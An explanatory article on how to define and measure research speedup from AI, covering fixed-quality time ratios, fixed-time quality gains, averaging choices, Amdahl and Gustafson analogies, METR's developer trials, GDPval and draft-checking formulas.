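# Defining research speedup from AI: fixed quality, fixed time, output volume and validated findings

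## What a research speedup compares

A research speedup is a ratio that compares research done with AI to the same research done without it. AI companies, economists and independent evaluators quote such ratios for an hour of programming, a researcher's month, or a year of progress at a whole laboratory. A claim that AI makes research "three times faster" may mean that work reaches a given standard in a third of the time, but it may also mean better work by the same deadline, more drafts, or more results that hold up when someone else checks them.

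Many writers say "uplift" instead of "speedup". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because researchers studying dangerous capabilities use it differently from those studying workplace performance. "Speedup" also implies an improvement, but AI tools can slow people down. A speedup below 1 is a slowdown.

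### Four choices behind the number

Every speedup depends on a unit of work, a clock, a quality bar and an unassisted baseline.

The unit of work may be one bug fix, one paper, or everything a researcher does in a month. When a comparison covers more than one task, the result also depends on how the tasks are averaged. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to 1.5 hours and shortens a ten-hour task to six. The time ratios, 1.5 and 0.6, average 1.05, a slowdown of 5 per cent, but total hours fall from 11 to 7.5, a saving of nearly a third. In *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of claims that AI saves time, Lijo (2026) constructs an example in which three common ways of averaging show the same tool increasing time by 21 per cent, increasing it by 10.5 per cent, and reducing it by 10.4 per cent. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, since that is what a manager who asks about savings wants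 to know.

A speedup can be measured in researcher hours, calendar time or money. An AI agent that works through the night may need ten minutes of its user's attention, take twelve hours on the calendar and run up a large computing bill, and each of these gives a different ratio. The ratio also depends on which activities are counted. Lijo compares two figures for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that the best models complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper includes the time an expert spends reviewing the output and redoing what fails, and reports a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5.

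METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also warns against reading a research speedup directly from its best-known statistic, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR says the conversion requires measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. In a different project, METR compared people and AI agents by monetary cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the comparison combined the costs of human labour, running the AI and the computing used in experiments.

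The quality bar is the standard work must meet to count as done. In a thought experiment by Lijo, two analysts must each write a one-page brief with figures from company filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand, and both get the same AI draft. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Without a quality bar, the first analyst's speedup is 2.6 and the second's is 15. If the bar is a brief with no wrong figures, the second analyst has not finished and has no speedup to report yet.

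The unassisted baseline is how the same work would go without AI. Nobody can observe it for a task that someone has already done with AI, so researchers estimate it, ideally by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without the tools. Such trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) began a new trial with software developers in August 2025 and concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. METR thinks this probably biases its estimate of the speedup downwards. A whole company has no control group, so the usual substitute is the company's own past. For example, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold of twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much.

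### The quality-time curve

A quality-time curve plots the quality of a piece of work against the time spent on it. A speedup compares two of these curves, one for the work without AI and one for the same work with it. The curves below use invented numbers for a literature review that an expert marks out of 100.

| Hours spent | Quality without AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
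| 10 | 40 | 68 |
| 20 | 60 | 75 |
| 30 | 72 | 80 |
| 40 | 80 | 82 |

The quality reached after $t$ hours is $Q_0(t)$ without AI and $Q_1(t)$ with it. The hours needed to reach quality $q$ are $T_0(q)$ without AI and $T_1(q)$ with it.

The horizontal gap between the curves gives the fixed-quality speedup, which is the unassisted time divided by the assisted time to reach the same quality bar:

$$S(q) = T_0(q) / T_1(q)$$

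The vertical gap gives the fixed-time quality gain, which is the quality reached with AI minus the quality reached without it in the same time:

$$G(t) = Q_1(t) - Q_0(t)$$

With a bar of 60, the review takes 20 hours without AI and 5 with it, a speedup of 4. With a bar of 80, it takes 40 hours without AI and 30 with it, a speedup of 1.3. The vertical gap between the curves also shrinks, from 40 points after five hours to 2 points after forty. "AI makes this review four times faster" is therefore true at a bar of 60 but far from true at 80. At a bar of 90, the speedup can't be computed because neither curve gets there within the forty hours.

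Hours and points don't convert at a constant rate, so the two gaps can't be treated as one quantity in different units. In the table, the review without AI takes five hours to improve from 20 to 40 points and ten hours to improve from 72 to 80. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI progress, assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so that an AI that does a task outstandingly well is equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. In the table, this would require a constant rate. The assumption keeps the model simple, but the paper acknowledges that it leaves a standard criticism of such models unanswered.

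### Counting results

Both gaps concern a single piece of work. The other two definitions count pieces of work over a period.

Output volume is a count of what researchers produce, whatever its quality, and the speedup in output volume is the number of items produced with AI, $N_1$, divided by the number produced without it in the same period, $N_0$:

$$V = N_1 / N_0$$

A validated finding is a research result that has passed a check independent of whoever produced it, and the speedup in validated findings multiplies each count by the share that passes, $p$, before dividing:

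$$R = (p_1 N_1) / (p_0 N_0)$$

Suppose a research group writes four papers a year without AI and twelve with it, and an outside team can reproduce the main result of three of the four unassisted papers and five of the twelve assisted ones. Output volume has tripled, but validated findings have gone from three to five, a speedup of about 1.7. If the outside team had reproduced only three of the twelve, the speedup in validated findings would be 1, and the team would have spent time checking nine papers whose main results it could not reproduce.

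Checking also misses some mistakes. These escaped errors end up in work that others rely on, and they inflate the count of validated findings until someone notices them. To measure them, Lijo proposes having independent auditors review finished work from both sides of the comparison without knowing which items had AI help.

### The same choice in computing

Computer engineers argued about fixed jobs and fixed time decades ago, when they were asking how much faster a program could run on many processors. Amdahl (1967) expected the gain to stay modest because some steps in a program have to run one after another, and extra processors cannot speed up those steps. He estimated that managing data took up about 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed in production runs. He also estimated that even a special-purpose machine that halved this overhead would reach only five to seven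 times the sequential rate.

Amdahl's paper has no equations, but a formula now carries his name. If $s$ is the share of the original running time that cannot go faster, and the rest goes $N$ times faster, then

$$\text{speedup for a fixed job} = 1 / (s + (1 - s)/N)$$

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that this formula seemed to rule out. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics simulations ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors. Their sequential shares were 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone outside academic research takes a job of fixed size and runs it on bigger and bigger machines. People with a faster machine use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and stop when the run takes as long as they are willing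 to wait. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long the old machine would have needed for the enlarged job. With $s'$ as the unspeedable share of time on the fast machine,

$$\text{speedup for a fixed time} = s' + (1 - s')N$$

The same formulas can be applied to a researcher instead of a program. Suppose AI can't help with 10 per cent of the work and does the rest ten times faster. Under Amdahl's formula, a ten-hour job takes 1.9 hours with AI, one hour for the part AI can't help with and 0.9 hours for the rest, so the speedup is 5.3. Under Gustafson's formula, the researcher still works ten hours, one on the part AI can't help with and nine on the part it accelerates. Those nine hours now produce what used to take ninety, so the day's work would have taken 91 hours without AI, and the speedup is 9.1.

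Both figures are correct, but the "10 per cent" is a share of unassisted time in the first calculation and of assisted time in the second. In the 91-hour job, the hour that can't be sped up is only 1.1 per cent of the unassisted time, and putting that share into Amdahl's formula again gives 9.1. The two formulas give the same speedup for any given job, so the figures differ only because they describe different jobs. Whether 9.1 fairly describes the researcher's gain depends on whether anybody wanted the additional 81 hours' worth of work.

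A note by METR (2026) on how AI changes people's choice of tasks gives an example with the same structure. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer keeps splitting the day evenly and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The original tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, a gain of 33 per cent. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, a gain of 50 per cent. Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas, respectively, give these figures when half the time goes to work that AI makes twice as fast. METR argues that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between the two.

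Researchers who test optimisation algorithms, programs that search for the best solution to a problem, can either measure how long an algorithm takes to reach a given quality (a fixed target) or what quality it reaches in a given time (a fixed budget). Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, prefer the fixed target because "ten times faster" has a plain meaning, whereas nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to reach a score twice as good. The choice can reverse a ranking. According to *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020), artificial immune systems, one family of such algorithms, typically take longer than evolutionary algorithms to find the optimum but provably outperform them when the budget is fairly small.

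### Safety research and capabilities research

In AI, people most want to know how capabilities research ranks against safety research. Capabilities research is work to make AI systems more able, such as finding a change that shortens training in the NanoGPT speedrun. Safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to show that they do. In red-teaming, for example, researchers try to provoke a model into breaking its rules so that its developers can fix the weakness. The speedrun task is crisp, meaning that it has a clear test of success that experts agree on, while red-teaming is fuzzier, since a search that finds nothing may just have been done poorly.

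If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, systems could become dangerous before anyone can control them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility and suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. It finds the evidence unclear on whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, and on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Speeding up safety research more than capabilities research would also carry a risk, because a company that believed its safety work was far ahead might take more chances.

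They recommend that AI companies track the difference. They say the easiest ways are to test AI systems on research tasks of both kinds and to survey staff; randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would also work but take much more effort. These methods do not all measure the same quantity. One proposed survey question asks staff what percentage speed-up they experience when they use AI tools for a task. The answer is a ratio of times, and each respondent supplies the quality bar and the baseline from memory. A test of AI systems usually produces a score, which measures quality.

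If a safety team reports a speedup of 2 and a team that trains new models reports 3, AI may be helping the second team more, or the second team may have a lower standard for finished work. Tests of the AI systems cannot yet show which is true, because most existing tests cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues list interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and red-teaming among the safety tasks that still need tests.

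## Time to reach a fixed quality

Fixed-quality speedup is unassisted time divided by assisted time. Experiments often report the percentage change in time instead, and the two are easy to confuse. Work that takes 50 per cent less time with AI has a speedup of 2, and work that takes 19 per cent longer has a speedup of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

### Judging the work and stopping the clock

Measuring time to a fixed quality requires a way to decide when the work is good enough. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. Programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and automatic tests checked whether it worked. Those with Copilot took 56 per cent less time than those without, a speedup of about 2.3. Automatic tests take little effort to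 run and treat both groups alike, but they only check what their author thought to test. A server can pass them and still be very hard for anyone else to maintain. A human reviewer can catch such faults but is slower and less consistent. If the workers themselves decide when they have finished, AI may change what they consider good enough as well as how fast they work.

Timing can stop when the worker submits the work, when a reviewer accepts it, or later. Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to write a piece of code without AI and six hours with it. After review, the programmer spends one hour correcting the unassisted version and three hours correcting the assisted one. The speedup is 1.67 if timing stops at submission and 1.22 if it stops at acceptance.

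Some attempts never reach the fixed quality, and the speedup ratio depends heavily on how researchers treat them. Suppose people try ten tasks with AI and ten similar tasks without it. With AI, they finish all ten in four hours each. Without AI, they finish eight in five hours each and give up on the other two after twenty hours each.

- If the researchers drop the two abandoned tasks, the speedup is 5/4, or 1.25.
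- If they cap them, recording each as a twenty-hour task, the average unassisted time is eight hours and the speedup is 2. This is probably too low, since the tasks would have taken more than twenty hours to finish.
- If they count them as failures, they divide all eighty unassisted hours by the eight finished tasks. That makes ten hours per finished task and a speedup of 2.5.

Leaving out abandoned tasks is the most common mistake to look for, because people are most likely to give up on the tasks where help would have made the most difference. Counting these tasks as failures and including the hours spent on them gives the hours spent per finished task, but this assumes that any other finished task could replace an abandoned one.

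### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools from the first half of 2025. The sixteen developers worked on open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

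Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the issues were defined before the coin flip, developers couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting one issue into several.

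Another contributor to the project typically reviewed the finished code under the project's usual high standards. Developers reported how long they worked on each issue, including corrections after the review. These corrections took an average of fifteen minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Becker and colleagues checked the self-reported times against the length of screen recordings for the same issues and found almost the same slowdown, 25 per cent from the recordings and 24 per cent from the reports.

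The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, so the estimated speedup was 0.84, and the true value is probably between 0.72 and 0.98.

The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which issues would take long, so their error was about the effect of AI rather than about estimating time in general. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask researchers how much AI speeds them up, because these developers had just done the work and were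 still off by about forty percentage points.

The trial dropped 13 issues that developers failed to complete, seven without AI and six with it, and another 24 that they deliberately abandoned, most often because the issue was too hard. Becker and colleagues checked the abandoned issues by hand and found no sign that random assignment had influenced the decision to abandon them. AI slowed developers who had left no assigned issue unfinished by accident by 21 per cent. A further 27 issues had not been through review when the trial ended, so the analysis gave them the average correction time for their group. When Becker and colleagues instead added a full hour of corrections to one group and none to the other, the slowdown was 14 or 23 per cent, depending on which group received the hour.

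The developers might have taken longer with AI because they did better work, but the evidence for this is weak. A quality bar only sets a minimum, so someone with AI may write additional tests or add a feature because it has become easy. Developers with AI wrote 47 per cent more code for each hour they had forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant, and more code is not necessarily better code. The developers who said AI had led them to do more on each issue were also slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts that they would be slowed down more.

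Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues think AI helped little partly because the developers already knew their projects well and the projects were large. They expect that the same tools could greatly speed up people who start a small new project or work on unfamiliar code.

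### Why METR distrusts its newer estimates

The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. In February 2026, METR published estimates from its second trial, which began in August 2025. The data covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
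|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect. The larger problem is that METR doesn't think the tasks and developers in the data represent the ones it wanted to study. Some developers refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it, so those tenfold speedups never entered the data. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

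Other problems affect the definition of the speedup itself. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two groups did not meet the same standard. Some ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, which made it hard to say how long any one task took. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Some also chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, so the time saved on a task may not reflect the value of the tools.

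METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It believes its estimates are too low because the people and tasks missing from the trial are the ones for which developers expected the most from AI. The first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong, but also that developers could tell which issues AI would help with most, since the slowdown disappeared on the issues where they had forecast the largest speedups. The missing tasks therefore probably have higher speedups than the tasks in the data, but how much higher is unknown.

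*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent after adjusting for differences between tasks and developers, compared with about 6 per cent for METR's data overall. Its author deliberately chose values that favour high speedups to explore how much selection could matter, and does not present the 20 per cent figure as a best guess.

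METR is considering several solutions to the problem, each with drawbacks. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but make recruitment even harder. It could give everyone the same set task, as the Copilot trial did, but then developers would no longer be doing work they chose themselves.

### One dataset, several answers

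Even if a trial has no missing tasks, researchers have to combine many task times into one number. Write $T_{0,i}$ for the unassisted time on task $i$ and $T_{1,i}$ for the assisted time, and suppose there are $n$ tasks. There are three common ways to average them:

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i T_{1,i}}{\sum_i T_{0,i}}$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_i \frac{T_{1,i}}{T_{0,i}}\right)^{1/n}$$

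$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{T_{1,i}}{T_{0,i}}$$

The ratio of means, the mean of ratios and the geometric mean all divide assisted time by unassisted time, so a value below 1 means AI saved time. In the earlier example, the one-hour task had a time ratio of 1.5 and the ten-hour task had a ratio of 0.6. The ratio of means is 0.68, the mean of ratios is 1.05, and the geometric mean is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.95.

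The ratio of means gives long tasks more weight because they contain more hours, while the mean of ratios and the geometric mean weight every task equally. The mean of ratios also depends on whether we average time ratios or speedups. For the same two tasks, averaging the time ratios gives 1.05, a 5 per cent slowdown, but averaging the speedups (0.67 and 1.67) gives 1.17, a 17 per cent speedup. The geometric mean gives the same answer either way.

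METR's 19 per cent came from a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI on issue $i$ and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random scatter not explained by the other terms. The equation includes the forecast because, by chance, the issues on which developers could use AI were slightly harder. The estimated effect of AI is $e^{\beta} = 1.19$.

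Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean. Becker and colleagues also read $e^{\beta}$ as a ratio of average times, which is correct if the random scatter is equally wide with and without AI. Lijo reanalysed their public data in October 2026 and found slightly wider scatter with AI, with a standard deviation on the log scale of 0.66 compared with 0.60. A wider spread raises the average because a few very slow issues add many hours. If the times are log-normal, the average is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the geometric mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation on the log scale. That factor is 1.24 with AI and 1.20 without, which adds almost 4 per cent to the ratio and turns a slowdown of 19 per cent into one of about 23 per cent. When Lijo estimated the ratio of means directly, the slowdown was 24 per cent.

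| How the times are averaged | Slowdown, adjusted for forecast difficulty | Slowdown, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 19% | 23% |
| Ratio of means | 24% | 34% |

Becker and colleagues had reported the 34 per cent themselves, alongside their main estimate. Lijo's new figures deserve some caution because the paper is unreviewed and Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared it with substantial help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. But Lijo reproduces METR's 19 per cent exactly before changing anything, and anyone can check the arithmetic against the same public data.

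The table omits the mean of ratios because this trial can't provide it. Each issue was done only once, either with AI or without it, so there is no pair of times to divide. For the same reason, the trial can't show on what share of issues AI saved time. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with anything from 3 to 82 per cent.

Lijo also disputes how certain the slowdown is. With a method designed for small numbers of participants, the confidence interval runs from 0.2 per cent faster to 42 per cent slower, so it just includes no effect. The choice of average also matters for METR's second trial. Using the ratio of means raises the returning developers' time saving from 18 to 25 per cent, and their speedup from 1.22 to 1.33.

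The geometric mean describes a typical task. If AI occasionally causes a very long delay, a research group could save time on its typical task but lose hours overall, and the ratio of means would show this loss.

### Checking a draft and redoing it

A speedup can also be estimated without a trial by adding up the steps of the work. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for a draft, checks it, and uses it if it is good enough. Otherwise the researcher throws it away and does the work by hand. Let

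- $H$ be the time the work takes without AI,
- $P$ the time to get a draft,
- $V$ the time to check it, and
- $p$ the chance that the draft is good enough.

The researcher always spends $P + V$. With probability $1 - p$ the draft fails, and the researcher then spends $H$ as well. The average time is therefore $P + V + (1 - p)H$, and

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{H}{P + V + (1 - p)H}$$

For example, a researcher might need ten hours to write the code for an experiment without AI. Getting a draft from the AI takes half an hour, and checking it takes an hour and a half. Half of the drafts are not good enough, and in those cases the researcher writes the code without AI. The average time with AI is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 hours, so the speedup is 10/7, or about 1.43.

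AI saves time only if the formula gives more than 1, which happens when $p$ is greater than $(P + V)/H$. In the example, more than 20 per cent of drafts must be good enough, since otherwise getting and checking them takes at least as much time as they save.

If the AI were perfect, $p$ would be 1 and the speedup would be

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{H}{P + V}$$

which is 5 in the example. No improvement in the quality of the drafts can raise the speedup above this as long as the researcher spends two hours on getting and checking each one. The same reasoning lies behind Amdahl's law, with prompting and checking as the part of the job that stays slow. A faster AI helps a little, since an instant draft would raise the ceiling to 6.7. To go further, the researcher has to check faster or check less, and a careful person would check less once the drafts had become reliable enough.

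The researcher could also ask for another draft instead of starting over by hand. If every draft has the same chance $p$ of being good enough, the researcher needs $1/p$ drafts on average, so the average time is $(P + V)/p$ and the speedup is $pH/(P + V)$, or 2.5 in the example. As before, this is faster than working by hand when $p > (P + V)/H$.

The assumption that every draft has the same chance of being good matters a lot. If the AI always gets half of the tasks right and the other half wrong, half of the drafts are good on average, but someone who keeps asking for new drafts of a task from the wrong half will never finish.

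### GDPval

OpenAI used this formula in its study of GDPval, the collection of professional tasks for which the previous section mentioned two very different speedups. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from an AI system and a professional. The speed analysis covers 220 of the tasks.

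The figure of roughly 100 times faster in OpenAI's announcement divides the professional's time by the time the model takes to produce an answer. To include reviewing and redoing, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each term in the formula. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, by their own account, which other professionals checked. Reviewing a piece of AI work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce a draft, and experts rated its draft better than the professional's 39 per cent of the time, so

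$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404} = 1.12$$

If the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 0.39 × 404/113.5, or 1.39. The paper gives the same calculation for three older OpenAI models.

| Model | Share of drafts that win | Model time only | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
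| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The order of the models by model time alone is the reverse of their order in the other two columns. GPT-4o writes drafts the fastest but would slow a professional down, because checking a draft takes 27 per cent as long as doing the task by hand and only 12.5 per cent of its drafts are worth keeping. GPT-5 takes more than three times as long to produce a draft, but it is the only one of the four models with a sizeable speedup.

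The ceiling for GPT-5 is 404/113.5, or 3.56. Lijo points out that this is also the speedup if a failed draft takes no time to fix. The actual speedup for this way of working should be between 1.12 and 3.56, since a professional would usually repair a flawed spreadsheet rather than start again.

The 109 minutes is how long graders took to compare work, which may differ from the time a professional would need to check a draft before sending it to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't count time spent reviewing work done by hand, which makes AI look worse because most workplaces do review such work. They also note that a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at checking, so repeated drafts may work better than they assumed. On the other hand, the tasks are unusually well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it shorter instructions that left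 it to work out the context, and a researcher's own projects rarely come with complete instructions.

GDPval's quality bar is also very high, since a draft counts as good only if it beats an experienced professional's work. Other experts rated only about 29 per cent of GPT-5's losing drafts unfit for use. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's version, and 23 per cent of the ratings favoured GPT-5, because experts often disagree about which work is better. If the bar were "fit for use", the share of good drafts would rise from 39 to roughly 82 per cent, and the formula would give a speedup of about 2.2. That overstates the gain, because a professional who only had to produce something usable would also need less than 404 minutes. If the professional needed 300 minutes, the speedup would be 1.8.

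### Higher bars and unnoticed errors

Raising the required quality can lower or raise the speedup. Suppose the research group in the earlier example now requires code to be documented and tested well enough for others to reuse, which increases the time by hand to twelve hours. If the AI is bad at meeting the new requirements, checking may take two and a half hours and only 30 per cent of drafts may pass, so the speedup falls from 1.43 to 12/11.4, or 1.05. If the AI meets them well enough that checking time and the share of drafts that pass stay the same, the speedup rises to 12/8, or 1.5.

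In METR's first trial, requirements beyond working code seem to have made AI less useful. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help, but it typically left out documentation, broke the project's formatting rules or skipped important tests. A project with lower standards could have accepted much of the same code.

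The error rate matters most when errors are common. If getting and checking a draft takes a fifth of the unassisted time, as in the example, the share of drafts that fail affects the speedup as follows.

| Share of drafts that fail | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4.8 |
| 0% | 5.0 |

On a ten-hour task, cutting the failure rate from 50 to 25 per cent saves two and a half hours, while cutting it from 1 per cent to zero saves six minutes.

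These figures assume that the researcher notices every bad draft. If the researcher catches only 80 per cent of them, and so redoes fewer, the average time falls from seven hours to six and the speedup rises from 1.43 to 1.67. People who trust the AI too much will therefore look especially fast, like the analyst in the earlier thought experiment who didn't check the brief.

Strictly, a figure like 1.67 is not a fixed-quality speedup, because one piece of code in ten doesn't meet the required quality. One way to correct the comparison is to calculate how long an escaped error would have to take to find and fix later to cancel out the time saved. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost, and it equals the time saved per task divided by the increase in escaped errors per task. In the example, AI saves four hours per task and adds 0.1 escaped errors, assuming that unassisted code has none,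 so the break-even cost is forty hours. If escaped errors take less time than that on average, AI still saves time overall. But catching all the errors would have taken only one more hour per task, so if each takes more than ten hours to find and fix later, the researcher would have done better to catch them all.

Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to management consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. Counting only time, the speedup was 1.44. The consultants with GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes each but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. AI was therefore worth using on that problem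 only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the task took without AI. Undoing a wrong answer can take far longer in research, since colleagues may spend weeks building on it before anyone notices.

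## Quality reached in a fixed time

Researchers often have a deadline and want to know how good their work can be by then. The fixed-time quality gain can be either the difference between quality with and without AI, $Q_1(t) - Q_0(t)$, or the ratio, $Q_1(t)/Q_0(t)$.

The main difficulty is that quality, unlike time, has no agreed unit. Suppose reviewers mark research proposals from 1 to 5, and AI raises a proposal from 2 to 4, which doubles the mark. If the reviewers had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the mark would have tripled, from 1 to 3. The difference is two grades on either scale, but using the difference to measure the gain assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as the step from 3 to 4.

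Percentages have the same problem. If a program that looks for dangerous AI outputs improves from catching 90 per cent of them to 99 per cent, it catches 1.1 times as many and misses a tenth as many. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure the ability of AI agents, notes that going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. As one alternative, it gives the number of "nines", $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. On this scale 90 per cent is 1, 99 per cent is 2 and 99.9 per cent is 3.

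Another option is to convert the quality back into time, by asking how long someone without AI would need to match it. In the literature review from the first section, five hours with AI produced the same quality as 20 without it, a factor of 4, and twenty hours with AI produced the same quality as about 34, a factor of 1.7. This is the fixed-quality speedup, measured at the quality the assisted researcher reached. It depends only on which work reviewers think is better, not on the numbers they assign to it. However, it requires measuring how quality without AI grows over time, and it can't be calculated if the assisted work is better than anything people managed without AI.

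### From a time speedup to a quality gain

A simple model links the two measures. Suppose quality without AI grows as a power of time,

$$Q_0(t) = A\,t^b$$

where $A$ sets the scale and $b$ describes how much additional time helps. If $b$ is 1, twice the time gives twice the quality. If $b$ is 0.25, twice the time gives only 19 per cent more. Now suppose AI makes all of the work $g$ times faster, so that $t$ hours with AI achieve what used to take $gt$ hours. Then

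$$Q_1(t) = Q_0(gt) = A(gt)^b = g^b\,Q_0(t)$$

and a time speedup of $g$ multiplies quality by $g^b$.

| $b$ | Quality ratio if work is 2 times faster | Quality ratio if work is 10 times faster | Speedup needed to double quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 16 |

A team could therefore truthfully report a tenfold speedup while its work at each deadline is only 78 per cent better. But $b$ also depends on the scale used to measure quality. If the team squared its quality scores, $b$ would double from 0.25 to 0.5, and the same tenfold speedup would make the work 3.16 times as good.

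The formula only works if $b$ and $g$ stay the same as the work goes on, which they often don't. Two points on a curve are enough to estimate $b$:

$$b = \frac{\ln\,(Q(t_2)/Q(t_1))}{\ln\,(t_2/t_1)}$$

For the literature review without AI, this gives 1 between five and ten hours, 0.58 between ten and twenty, and 0.42 between twenty and forty. The speedup also falls as the required mark rises.

Sometimes each doubling of time adds the same number of points, say $c$. A time speedup of $g$ then adds $c\log_2 g$ points at every deadline. METR notes that many studies report roughly this pattern when AI systems get more compute to work on a problem. The difference between the assisted and unassisted scores stays the same as the deadline moves back, but their ratio shrinks because the unassisted score keeps growing. The shrinking ratio therefore doesn't mean that AI helps less on long projects.

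### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

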